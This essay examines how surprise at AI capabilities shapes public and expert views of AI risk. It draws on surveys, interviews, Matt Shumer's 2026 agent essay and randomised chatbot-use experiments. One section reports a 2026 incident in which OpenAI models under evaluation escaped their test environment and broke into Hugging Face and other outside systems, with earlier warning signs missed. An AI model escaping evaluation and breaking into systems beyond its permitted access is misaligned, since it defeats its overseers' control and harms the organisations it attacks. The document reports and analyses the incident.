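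He also borrowed an example from the early days of nuclear physics, which shows that experts can agree about a probability and still want opposite policies. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative course was to play this down. Leo Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume that it would work and take precautions.

### A field that had already had its shock

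Researchers in natural language processing, who try to make human language usable by computers, had more immediate worries than extinction. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former members of the field about the period since 2017. For many of them, the big surprise was GPT-3 in 2020.

Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on problems that his recent doctoral students had written dissertations about. He realised that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he describes the result as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford gave GPT-3 logic questions to show his research group that it was only a party trick. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to them that it was much more than that.

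Callison-Burch had not predicted ChatGPT, but he felt prepared when it arrived because he had already been through the experience once. Others were less prepared. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, said that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week later, someone asked whether it would be the field's last. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student himself, remembers cynicism and "quiet quitting", although nobody he knew left. A student brought Christiane Fellbaum of Princeton a paper with her name on it. She leafed through it, trying to refresh her memory, until the student burst out laughing and told her ChatGPT had written it.

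Most of these researchers talked about careers, lost research topics and the growing power of companies. Fellbaum, however, said that the consequences for education and the question of where humans fit in keep her awake at night. Two of the 19 moved into organisations or jobs concerned with AI safety, but neither describes being converted by ChatGPT. Sam Bowman, now at the AI company Anthropic, used to check the results that researchers submitted to public tests of language ability. In the years after 2018 he noticed that the winning entries were increasingly old ideas on a larger scale, and he concluded that the stakes would rise. Julian Michael had been interested in the implications of GPT-3, and now calls himself an alignment researcher, someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He mentioned this work while explaining that his old field risked becoming irrelevant.

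Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, became one of the best-known critics of language models. Like Karla Ortiz, she had a low opinion of the machines but was seriously concerned about their effects. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a clever octopus that intercepts human messages and learns to imitate them without ever knowing what life on land is like. She then wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Timnit Gebru and others, about the dangers of making the models ever larger. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, shared Bender's doubts about the models but wasn't distressed by them. She said the only reason to be upset would be a belief that language was "done", and she didn't think it was.

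Quanta Magazine chose whom to interview and edited their answers, and some interviewees were recalling events from eight years earlier. The interviews are good evidence that expertise does not prevent shock, but we need surveys to know how common it was.

### Earlier dates and the same estimate of danger

The research group AI Impacts happened to survey AI researchers just before ChatGPT's release and again about a year later. In the summer of 2022, it received responses from 738 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In the autumn of 2023, it received 2,778 responses from researchers drawn from a wider set of conferences and journals. Both times, the group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

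| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar from AI | 5% | 5% |

The first date moved 13 years closer in a single year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of extinction risk did not change. If surprise about what machines can do led directly to greater fear of them, both figures should have changed.

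However, a person can expect human-level AI sooner than before and keep the same estimate of the risk without contradicting themselves. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that somebody builds human-level AI, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if they do. Suppose a researcher is sure that somebody will build it eventually, and puts the second chance at 5%. The question in the table had no deadline, so the researcher's answer is 5% whether they expect human-level AI in 2047 or 2060. If the question had asked about a catastrophe by 2050, and the researcher's estimate of the chance of human-level AI by then had risen from 40% to 60%, the answer would have risen from 2% to 3%.

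An earlier date leaves less time to work out how to control the machines, which is a good reason to expect the second probability to rise too. Bengio and Hinton both became more worried as their timelines shortened. Perhaps most researchers did not reason this way, or perhaps some did while others were reassured that the new chatbots usually did what people asked. A median can also stay the same while individual estimates above and below it change, and 5% is a round number that people tend to choose for something unlikely but not absurd.

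The answers are also sensitive to wording. The 2023 respondents put doing every task and automating every occupation 69 years apart, although the two sound like almost the same achievement. In both years, people who were asked about extinction caused specifically by a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI of any kind, which ought to be at least as likely. I therefore trust the direction of the change in dates more than the dates themselves, and I would not treat 5% as a precise measure of anyone's fear. Because this was not a panel survey, part of the change could also come from the different mix of respondents.

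Researchers collected 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from LessWrong, an online forum whose members have debated the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. The posts came from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. The researchers distinguished "abstract" risks, such as a future superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of some goal, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using present systems to write malware.

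Their classifier worked by comparing meanings:

1. The researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each kind of risk.
2. A program converted these sentences and every post into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers.
3. For each kind of risk, a post's score was 0.7 × its similarity to the closest model sentence + 0.3 × its average similarity to all 32.
4. The higher score decided the label.

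The share of posts labelled tangible rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after. When the researchers kept only the 55% of posts that the program classified most confidently, they still found a moderate shift (0.41 standard deviations) and a smaller one (0.29) around the release of GPT-4.

To check the program, three people labelled 40 posts and agreed on the right answers. The program matched 34 of them (85%), slightly better than the people's agreement with each other before they conferred. With only 40 posts, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 93%. The researchers also used the program's mistakes on these posts, only six in all, to decide how confident a classification had to be.

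A more serious problem is that at least one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT. A post written after ChatGPT's release would therefore tend to score as more tangible even if it mentioned ChatGPT only as an example, so some of the shift may be a change in vocabulary. Even if all of the shift is real, it shows only what members discussed, and they could have written more about malware while becoming more afraid of superintelligence.

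### Writers who preferred a machine's prose

Professional writers can be experts on a language model's output without knowing much about how the model works. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 of them, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and asked them to imitate well-known authors such as Marilynne Robinson in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models did the same task from the same instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors.

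The writers judged pairs of passages, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which and without ever judging their own work. So did 131 people with no special training. A majority vote decided each pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judges preferred the machine's passage:

| | Instructions and examples only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
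| Writers, on closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Other judges, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Other judges, on closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The writers' expertise helped them judge ordinary chatbot prose, probably because they recognised its clichés and overwrought phrasing, but fine-tuning removed most of those clues. The untrained judges often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are weaker evidence of quality. The passages were also short, and human writers may not do their best work when imitating someone else.

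A few weeks later, 21 of the writers gave hour-long interviews about their choices, now knowing which passages a machine had written. Chakrabarty and Dhillon sorted their reactions into five themes, two of which closely match steps in the shock hypothesis. In "expectation violation", the discovery clashed with what writers had believed about AI or their own ability to spot it. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had a "chilled feeling", and another called the discovery "deeply distressing". In "capability reassessment", writers substantially changed their view of what AI could do. One had not expected it to understand irony, and concluded that AI was "a lot more threatening than people anticipate".

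These accounts are valuable because the writers had committed to a judgement before they learned the truth, so they could not claim afterwards to have disliked the machine's prose all along. But the researchers did not measure the writers' views on AI before the experiment or report how many writers expressed each theme. The questions were about writing, so we can't tell from the remark about AI being threatening whether the writers in general became more worried about AI outside their profession.

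The procedure may also have made the shock worse. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages to look over, and in every pair the machine's passage had been preferred to the human's. In ten of them a judge had preferred it to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred it to a colleague's. Some pairs came from the first round, in which the writers had usually preferred human work, so a random selection would have been less upsetting. On the other hand, some writers had refused to take part because the researchers worked on AI, so the study probably missed some of the people most hostile to AI.

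Several writers responded by shifting the value they saw in writing to something AI could not provide, such as the thinking a person does while drafting. This fits Hullman and colleagues' argument about AI art. Others wanted publishers to disclose the use of AI, or called for stronger copyright law and unions. One doubted that AI would eliminate creative writing jobs, because readers like to have a name attached to a book.

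## AI agents in 2026: surprise among people already used to chatbots

The passages that upset the professional writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment were only a few hundred words long. In early 2026, some people who had used chatbots for years said they were still surprised to give an AI system a long piece of work, go away, and come back to find it finished.

### From an answer to a finished job

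A chatbot answers one message at a time. If someone asks it for a program to sort their invoices, it writes the code, and they have to run it, discover that it fails, paste in the error and ask again. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, does most of this itself. Developers build one by connecting a language model to software that can act on a computer, and running the two in a loop:

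1. The user describes the result they want.
2. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or running a program.
3. The software performs the action and adds the outcome to the text the model works from.
4. The model uses that outcome, including any error message, to choose another action.
5. The loop repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the user stops it.

A slight improvement in accuracy can turn an AI agent that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. Someone who asks only single questions would barely notice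 the improvement from 99% to 99.9%.

### Matt Shumer's essay

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer posted a 5,000-word essay on X, *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026). He runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, so he was already used to fluent text from a machine. He wrote that he could now describe in plain English what he wanted built, leave for hours, and return to find it done better than he could have done it himself. Wikipedia's article on the essay quotes his remark that one of the newest models had something that "felt, for the first time, like judgment".

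Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. In the version Fortune republished the next day, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he said the public was in the "this seems overblown" phase. He thought most people were judging AI by tools they had tried in 2023 or 2024.

Shumer supported that last point with figures from METR, a research group that tracks the length of task AI can complete unaided. He cited a doubling every four to seven months, which would multiply the length by between 11 and 64 over two years. Anyone who had last tried AI in early 2024 would have a very outdated idea of what it could do, at least on the sort of tasks METR uses.

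The post had 73 million views within two days, but according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), X's figures are not always reliable, and a view doesn't mean someone read the post's 5,000 words. Shumer told CNBC his core message was that people in the workforce should start using and experimenting with AI. Like Ethan Mollick after ChatGPT, he was shocked and recommended using AI more. He also sells an AI product, which gives him a reason to tell the story this way, though it doesn't make his account false.

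Shumer's critics mostly accepted that agents had improved but disagreed with him about how alarmed to be. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but said this was the one thing Shumer got right. They called his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* recommended the essay but said it drew questionable conclusions from some correct facts.

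In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón pointed out that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal, and that the comparison with COVID-19 fails because the virus spread regardless of human institutions. Companies adopt AI through budgets, contracts and liability rules, all of which take time. This is a good objection to Shumer's timetable, but a weaker one to his account of what happened at his own desk, which is the part that matters for the study of surprise.

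### Getting "AGI-pilled"

By March, writers were using the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who had gone through this kind of conversion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, and "pilled" means converted to a belief, after the red pill in the film *The Matrix*. In *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, Rinehart (2026) applied the term to Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, who had told a panel about the moment she realised that language models could produce work to rival a human's.

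Rinehart wrote that people in her position are first taken aback by what the machine can do, then speechless because they can't say what separates them from it. This is one of the clearest descriptions of ontological shock in the writing on AI, but his example is a machine-written essay, which ChatGPT could already attempt in 2022. So not all the surprises of 2026 were about agents. Some people were just discovering abilities that others had encountered years earlier.

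The shock changed how Rinehart, who works on AI policy, saw machines, but it led him mainly to philosophy rather than to campaigning against extinction from AI. He suggested that moral responsibility, or even a soul, might distinguish humans, rather than the ability to reason or use language. He saw the fear that AI will kill everyone as a dramatised version of an older truth, that people can build things they are not wise enough to handle. He also thought the policy debate over capabilities and safety tests was missing the deeper questions.

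### Why most users did not share the experience

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column published in September, called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". VandeHei and Allen explained the difference by imagining two people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches rapidly improving models all day and spends evenings discussing with colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

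These are sketches, not survey respondents, but the explanation is plausible. The manager has probably never given an agent a long task, so he has never had the experience Shumer described. He may not have a suitable task to give, because much of a manager's day is spent in meetings and making decisions about people, whereas a programmer's work is already on a computer and the result can often be tested. Staff at AI companies also use new models weeks before release, so they may be reacting to something the public cannot yet try.

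Surveys are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four American adults used chatbots daily. That includes both people who ask for recipes and people who leave an agent running all afternoon, so the second group must be smaller, but the figure doesn't show how much smaller. Selection is also a problem, since the people who spend their evenings talking about AI may have joined an AI company because they already thought AI was momentous.

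Shumer wanted his essay to reach people who had missed all this. Abram Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, read it as urging people who can't tell one AI product from another to start using the technology soon, and complained that nobody in the industry speaks "normie". Someone who read about machines with judgement, then tried a free chatbot and got a passable email, could reasonably have concluded that Shumer was exaggerating.

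However, people could be surprised or worried by AI without using an agent. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released in March, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Pew found that more adults expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. According to VandeHei and Allen, most of the backlash until then had been about lost jobs, faked recordings, power bills and data centres.

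### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most alarming event of the summer involved agents that hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used. Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

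OpenAI was testing the models when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that neither company knew at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

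OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety", but other AI executives were already demanding more detail. The company published a technical report on 26 August. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also got into other outside systems. For anyone judging AI companies, OpenAI's failure to respond to the earlier signs was probably more worrying than the original announcement, because it involved the people responsible for monitoring the models.

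The two companies drew conclusions that suited their existing positions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Delangue, whose business depends on openly shared models, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender. Neither argument was for building less capable systems, although both companies had just seen an AI system do something they had not intended.

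### "I don't feel that anymore"

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is unusually direct testimony that the incident changed someone's mind. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many work on AI risk.) The writer makes videos for an AI safety organisation. In 2022 they had read a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They found the list intellectually convincing, but it "didn't feel that real", and they did little about it.

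Over the following years the writer moved towards a milder view, in which AI would cause mass unemployment or surveillance but probably not extinction. They put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15%, a figure they say they based on mood. While working on a video about Yudkowsky's latest book, they privately scoffed at the idea that an AI would use a laboratory evaluation as an opportunity to escape, but OpenAI then announced something very similar. The writer now thinks a serious loss of control will happen unless society responds, but that a response is more likely than not to change that course.

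This case is mostly evidence of a change in feeling. The writer already knew the argument and worked in the field, and says the vividness of the incident removed a belief that had acted as an emotional buffer. They had also, in effect, made a specific prediction that failed, so it was reasonable to revise their beliefs. But the revision went well beyond the evidence. An agent that breaks into one company's systems, where staff catch and contain it, is still far from one that can survive on the internet against determined opposition.

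The encounter was also second-hand. The writer had used the latest models a great deal and considered them expert in almost every subject, without being frightened. The change came from reading the news, which is the public route in Pollak and colleagues' account. One reader commented that they had gone through the same change, but that a METR report on Anthropic had triggered it. Reading a document may affect people who already know the arguments as strongly as seeing a demonstration.

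The writer was scared and "freaked out", but also calmer, because they no longer had to reconcile an intellectual worry with a gut feeling that nothing so strange could happen. They had already wanted outside regulation of AI companies and became more confident in that view. We can't tell from one essay how common this reaction was.

### Did public opinion move?

Before the incident, some analysts expected that an event like this could change opinion quickly. Discussing its own polling, The Argument made a comparison with abortion, where surveys did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. A proper test would ask similar samples the same questions just before and just after 21 July, but no published poll appears to have done this.

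The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 American adults surveyed in February and March and 1,320 surveyed between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey happened to end two days before OpenAI's announcement, so the results would make an excellent baseline for a later survey. Pew's finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the announcement because it was published in August, but according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, the fieldwork took place from 22 to 28 June.

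Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the incident, in polls six months apart. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Ticong, 2026, *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*). The September edition of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) put the figure at 53%, which the pollsters called little changed. This is evidence against a large, lasting rise in expected harm. But someone could become much more afraid of rogue agents without expecting one to affect their day-to-day life.

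In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Both polls also came after OpenAI's announcement. The September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, before the incident, but another shock had occurred by then.

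On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 142 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. Any change in opinion by then could have come as easily from Coxon, Hubinger or the companies as from Hugging Face.

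Concern was high in the autumn polls. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, two months after the most famous case of agents acting on their own, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and only 33% about autonomous agents.

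Reactions also differed by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September, compared with 29% of Republicans.

### Do surprises wear off or add up?

Habituation, psychologists' term for a weakening response to something repeated, seems to happen with AI. Christopher Callison-Burch felt prepared for ChatGPT because GPT-3 had already given him a crisis, and by early 2026 TheWrap was calling Hollywood's alarms over new video generators almost routine. But habituation tends to be specific to the stimulus, so a different one can bring the response back. Shumer, who was used to machines that wrote, was startled when one finished his work.

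The opposite view is that surprises accumulate. Douglas Hofstadter's distress in 2023 followed about twenty years in which machines had given him pause. The reaction to Coxon may be a larger example. VandeHei and Allen observed that Anthropic's chief executive and others had given similar warnings for years, but that this one reached a Washington "already rattled" by the Hugging Face incident. Within two days even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. The incident may have prepared politicians to listen, but the approaching midterm elections and the unpopularity of data centres may have done so too.

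The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate surprise from worry. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that companies will disastrously lose control of AI, and that incidents like the one in July are twice as likely if that is going to happen. By Bayes' rule, each incident doubles the odds, so three incidents raise them from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. Each incident surprises this person a little less than the last, because they have come to expect them, but leaves them more worried.

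Someone else could draw the opposite lesson from the same events. If each alarming incident does little visible damage, they may decide that companies can contain such incidents and that people who warn of catastrophe are raising false alarms. Shumer risked this reaction when he compared AI to a virus that changed the whole world in about three weeks. Readers who saw no such change by the spring had some reason to discount the next warning.

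People who follow AI closely have given good testimony for accumulation, although those who were unmoved are less likely to have written essays. For the general public, the evidence is thin. A 3-point rise in one poll and a 2-point fall in another are consistent with slow accumulation, with habituation, or with most people having paid little attention. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people after each new event and ask separately how surprised they were and how worried they had become.

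## Experiments that assigned people to use a chatbot

Surveying the same people after each new event would show how their views changed, but not whether using AI caused the change. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) reported that young Americans who were familiar with AI tended to be more optimistic about it, but said the study had not determined whether use changes attitudes. People who already liked AI may have used it more.

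An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses the system. Several teams have run such experiments since 2023, and most found that participants' attitudes to AI either did not change or became more favourable.

### A short conversation in April 2023

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model that also ran the free version of ChatGPT, and the others had none. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick out a convenient result afterwards. They asked participants about fear of the chatbot itself, about how human it seemed, and about AI in medicine, recruitment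 and government.

Talking to the chatbot made people fear it less, enjoy it more, and view its abilities more critically and realistically. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine. Their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not change, and neither did their hope about what AI could do for society.

So the participants became less afraid of the chatbot while taking a more sober view of its abilities. Under the shock hypothesis, a first encounter raises a person's opinion of the machine, which causes alarm. Here, some people seem to have arrived with an exaggerated idea of the machine, which became less exaggerated after they used it. People in the comparison group had no such conversation, so those new to chatbots could only report their fear of an imagined one. An ordinary conversation could easily be less frightening than what they imagined.

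### Three work tasks in July 2023

The largest direct test of the effect on AI risk attitudes took place three months later in the United Kingdom. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults through the polling company YouGov. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to manage without it. The tasks became harder as they went on:

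1. Improve an email about a workplace dispute, which was full of mistakes and written in a harsh tone.
2. Judge how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, one for and one against a universal basic income.
3. Answer three questions about a complicated passage, adapted from a practice test for American law schools.

The whole survey took about 28 minutes. The researchers paid twice the usual rate and offered a bonus to the best 10% in each group, so people had a reason to try. Straight after the tasks, everyone answered questions about their job, AI and social policy. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement about AI, or thought the event likely within five years:

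| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me at work | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
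| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The first four differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though the last two could be. In their registered predictions, Haslberger and colleagues expected people who used ChatGPT to be more afraid of losing their jobs, think worse of AI and want more help from the government. Only the prediction about government help came true.

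The fall in the share who saw a threat to humanity is surprising, because none of the tasks concerned humanity's future. If ChatGPT had no effect on that answer, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand experiments. The researchers tested ten outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, but this result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The result on government limits is slightly less robust.

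However, the researchers had told the comparison group not to use ChatGPT, and being forbidden a tool may make it seem more powerful or more suspect. An earlier trial run included a group who heard nothing about AI beforehand, but the researchers dropped that group because its members gave worse answers and a substantial share of them used ChatGPT anyway. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 10-point gap came from reassured users and how much from non-users who had become warier.

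The social-policy results need more caution. People in the ChatGPT group rated their support for government training 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale, and placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10. Editing an email with a chatbot seems unlikely to change anyone's political ideology, and the researchers also doubt that it did. They suggest that people who had just backed left-wing policies wanted to seem consistent. Another possible explanation is the second task, in which both groups read arguments about a universal basic income. People who used ChatGPT for this task also read ChatGPT's assessment of the arguments, which may have influenced their views.

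Haslberger and colleagues prefer a "sociotropic" explanation, meaning that people were thinking about society as well as themselves. On this view, users expected to benefit from AI but thought others might not, and wanted the government to help those people. The researchers proposed this explanation after their own predictions failed, so it needs a new test. The journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), makes the narrower claim that using AI strengthened support for "activating" policies, such as training, that help people into work. In the earlier version, the effects on support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

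If the sociotropic account is right, support for government action on AI includes two attitudes that can move in opposite directions. Users became less keen on restricting the technology and keener on helping people who lose out from it. A trade union might welcome the increased support for helping those people, though a campaigner for slower AI development would regret the weaker support for restrictions.

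### Who took part

Everyone in the British experiment already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not put ChatGPT inside the survey at the time and needed people who could open it themselves. In April and May 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had used ChatGPT. About 82% never had, and only 5,350 had their own account. The experiment recruited its participants from those 5,350. Two thirds of the participants were men, and nearly four fifths had a degree.

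For most participants, this was not a first encounter, so Haslberger and colleagues expect that any "wow" effect was weaker than it would be among complete beginners. But many participants had hardly used their accounts. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. When the researchers left out the frequent users, the results were similar but less certain, because fewer people remained.

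It is harder to say whether a stronger "wow" would make beginners more fearful, as the shock hypothesis predicts, or more enthusiastic. Before the experiment, women were about 10 points more likely than men to want limits on AI, but ChatGPT had a similar effect on both groups' views about limits and the threat to humanity. That is mildly reassuring about the lopsided sample, though women who opened a ChatGPT account in early 2023 may not be typical of women who hadn't.

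### How small an effect can an experiment detect?

Schmidt and colleagues found no change in broad hopes for AI, while Haslberger and colleagues found a marked change in a belief about humanity as a whole. The size of the experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose *n* people in each group answer a yes-or-no question, and about half of them say yes. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the groups typically strays from the truth by luck, is:

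√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

With 500 people in each group, the standard error is 0.032, or about 3 percentage points, which matches the British experiment. With 110 in each, as in the April 2023 experiment if its groups were equal, it is 0.067, or nearly 7 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is about twice its standard error, so the difference would have to be about 6 points in the larger experiment and about 13 in the smaller one.

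Suppose that using a chatbot really does lower the share of people who see AI as a threat by 10 percentage points. An experiment with 500 people in each group would find a significant difference almost nine times in ten, but one with 110 in each would find it only about one time in three. Questions answered on a scale provide somewhat more information per person, but even with those, the smaller experiment would find a significant difference only about half the time.

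This weakens the contrast in the smaller experiment between medicine, where fear fell, and more speculative uses, where it did not. Even if the true effect was the same for both, chance could easily have made only one result statistically significant. The finding that people felt better about the chatbot itself is more reliable, because an experiment of that size can only detect fairly large effects. The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect on wider attitudes, in either direction.

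The British experiment's estimate of a 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to reliably detect a 3-point change, the size of the rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll between August and September 2026.

### Reassured by its usefulness or by its mistakes?

Haslberger and colleagues consider two reasons why people who used ChatGPT were not more worried about their jobs. They may have found it so useful that they thought only about how it would help them, or so unimpressive that it seemed to pose no danger. The researchers favour the first explanation, because the vast majority of users rated it useful or very useful.

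The participants' own words give the other explanation some support. At the end, the researchers asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and a program sorted the answers by theme. People in the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limitations of current AI, and slightly less about job losses and what to do about them. The shifts were only about 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The overall tone was the same in both groups. (The researchers had to throw out 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, all but one of them from the group that had been using it.)

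Both explanations could be true of the same person, who might find ChatGPT handy for emails and also notice it making things up. But they imply opposite reactions to better systems. If people relax because a chatbot is useful, a more useful one should relax them further. If they are reassured because it is clumsier than they had feared, a system that does the whole job without a mistake could remove that reassurance. Most participants in 2023 were probably using GPT-3.5, since 84% of the account holders YouGov found had free accounts. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which will happen.

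*Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) brought participants to a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT and varied how they used it. Simply using ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI. The effect was greatest when they had some guidance in exploring what it could do and no practical task to finish. This kind of use also encouraged "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every major problem, and uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

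These people seem to have raised their estimate of AI and become more favourable to it, which is hard to explain by disappointment. Ethan Mollick reacted similarly to ChatGPT. The participants in April 2023 became more realistic about a chatbot's abilities, but this needn't contradict the more favourable view, because someone can notice mistakes in today's chatbot and assume that next year's won't make them. However, a person may accept AI in general and still want strict rules for its most dangerous uses.

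In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave more than 400 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and produced better writing. Having access to it also made them both more concerned and more excited about automation. A survey that put concern and excitement at opposite ends of one scale could have missed this, because the two changes would partly cancel out.

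The choice of tasks may explain why concern rose there and not in the British experiment. Rewriting an angry email is a generic task, but a marketing specialist who watches ChatGPT draft a press release sees it do part of their own job. The professional writers who preferred a machine's imitation to a colleague's were upset for a similar reason. If this explanation is right, experiments with generic tasks will tend to underestimate how much people worry when AI does work they are paid for.

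Economists have run many more experiments of this kind. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews trials in which researchers randomly gave generative AI to consultants, web developers, customer service agents and others to measure their productivity. With little extra effort, those researchers could also have asked participants a few questions about the dangers of AI before and after, and there could have been much better evidence by now.

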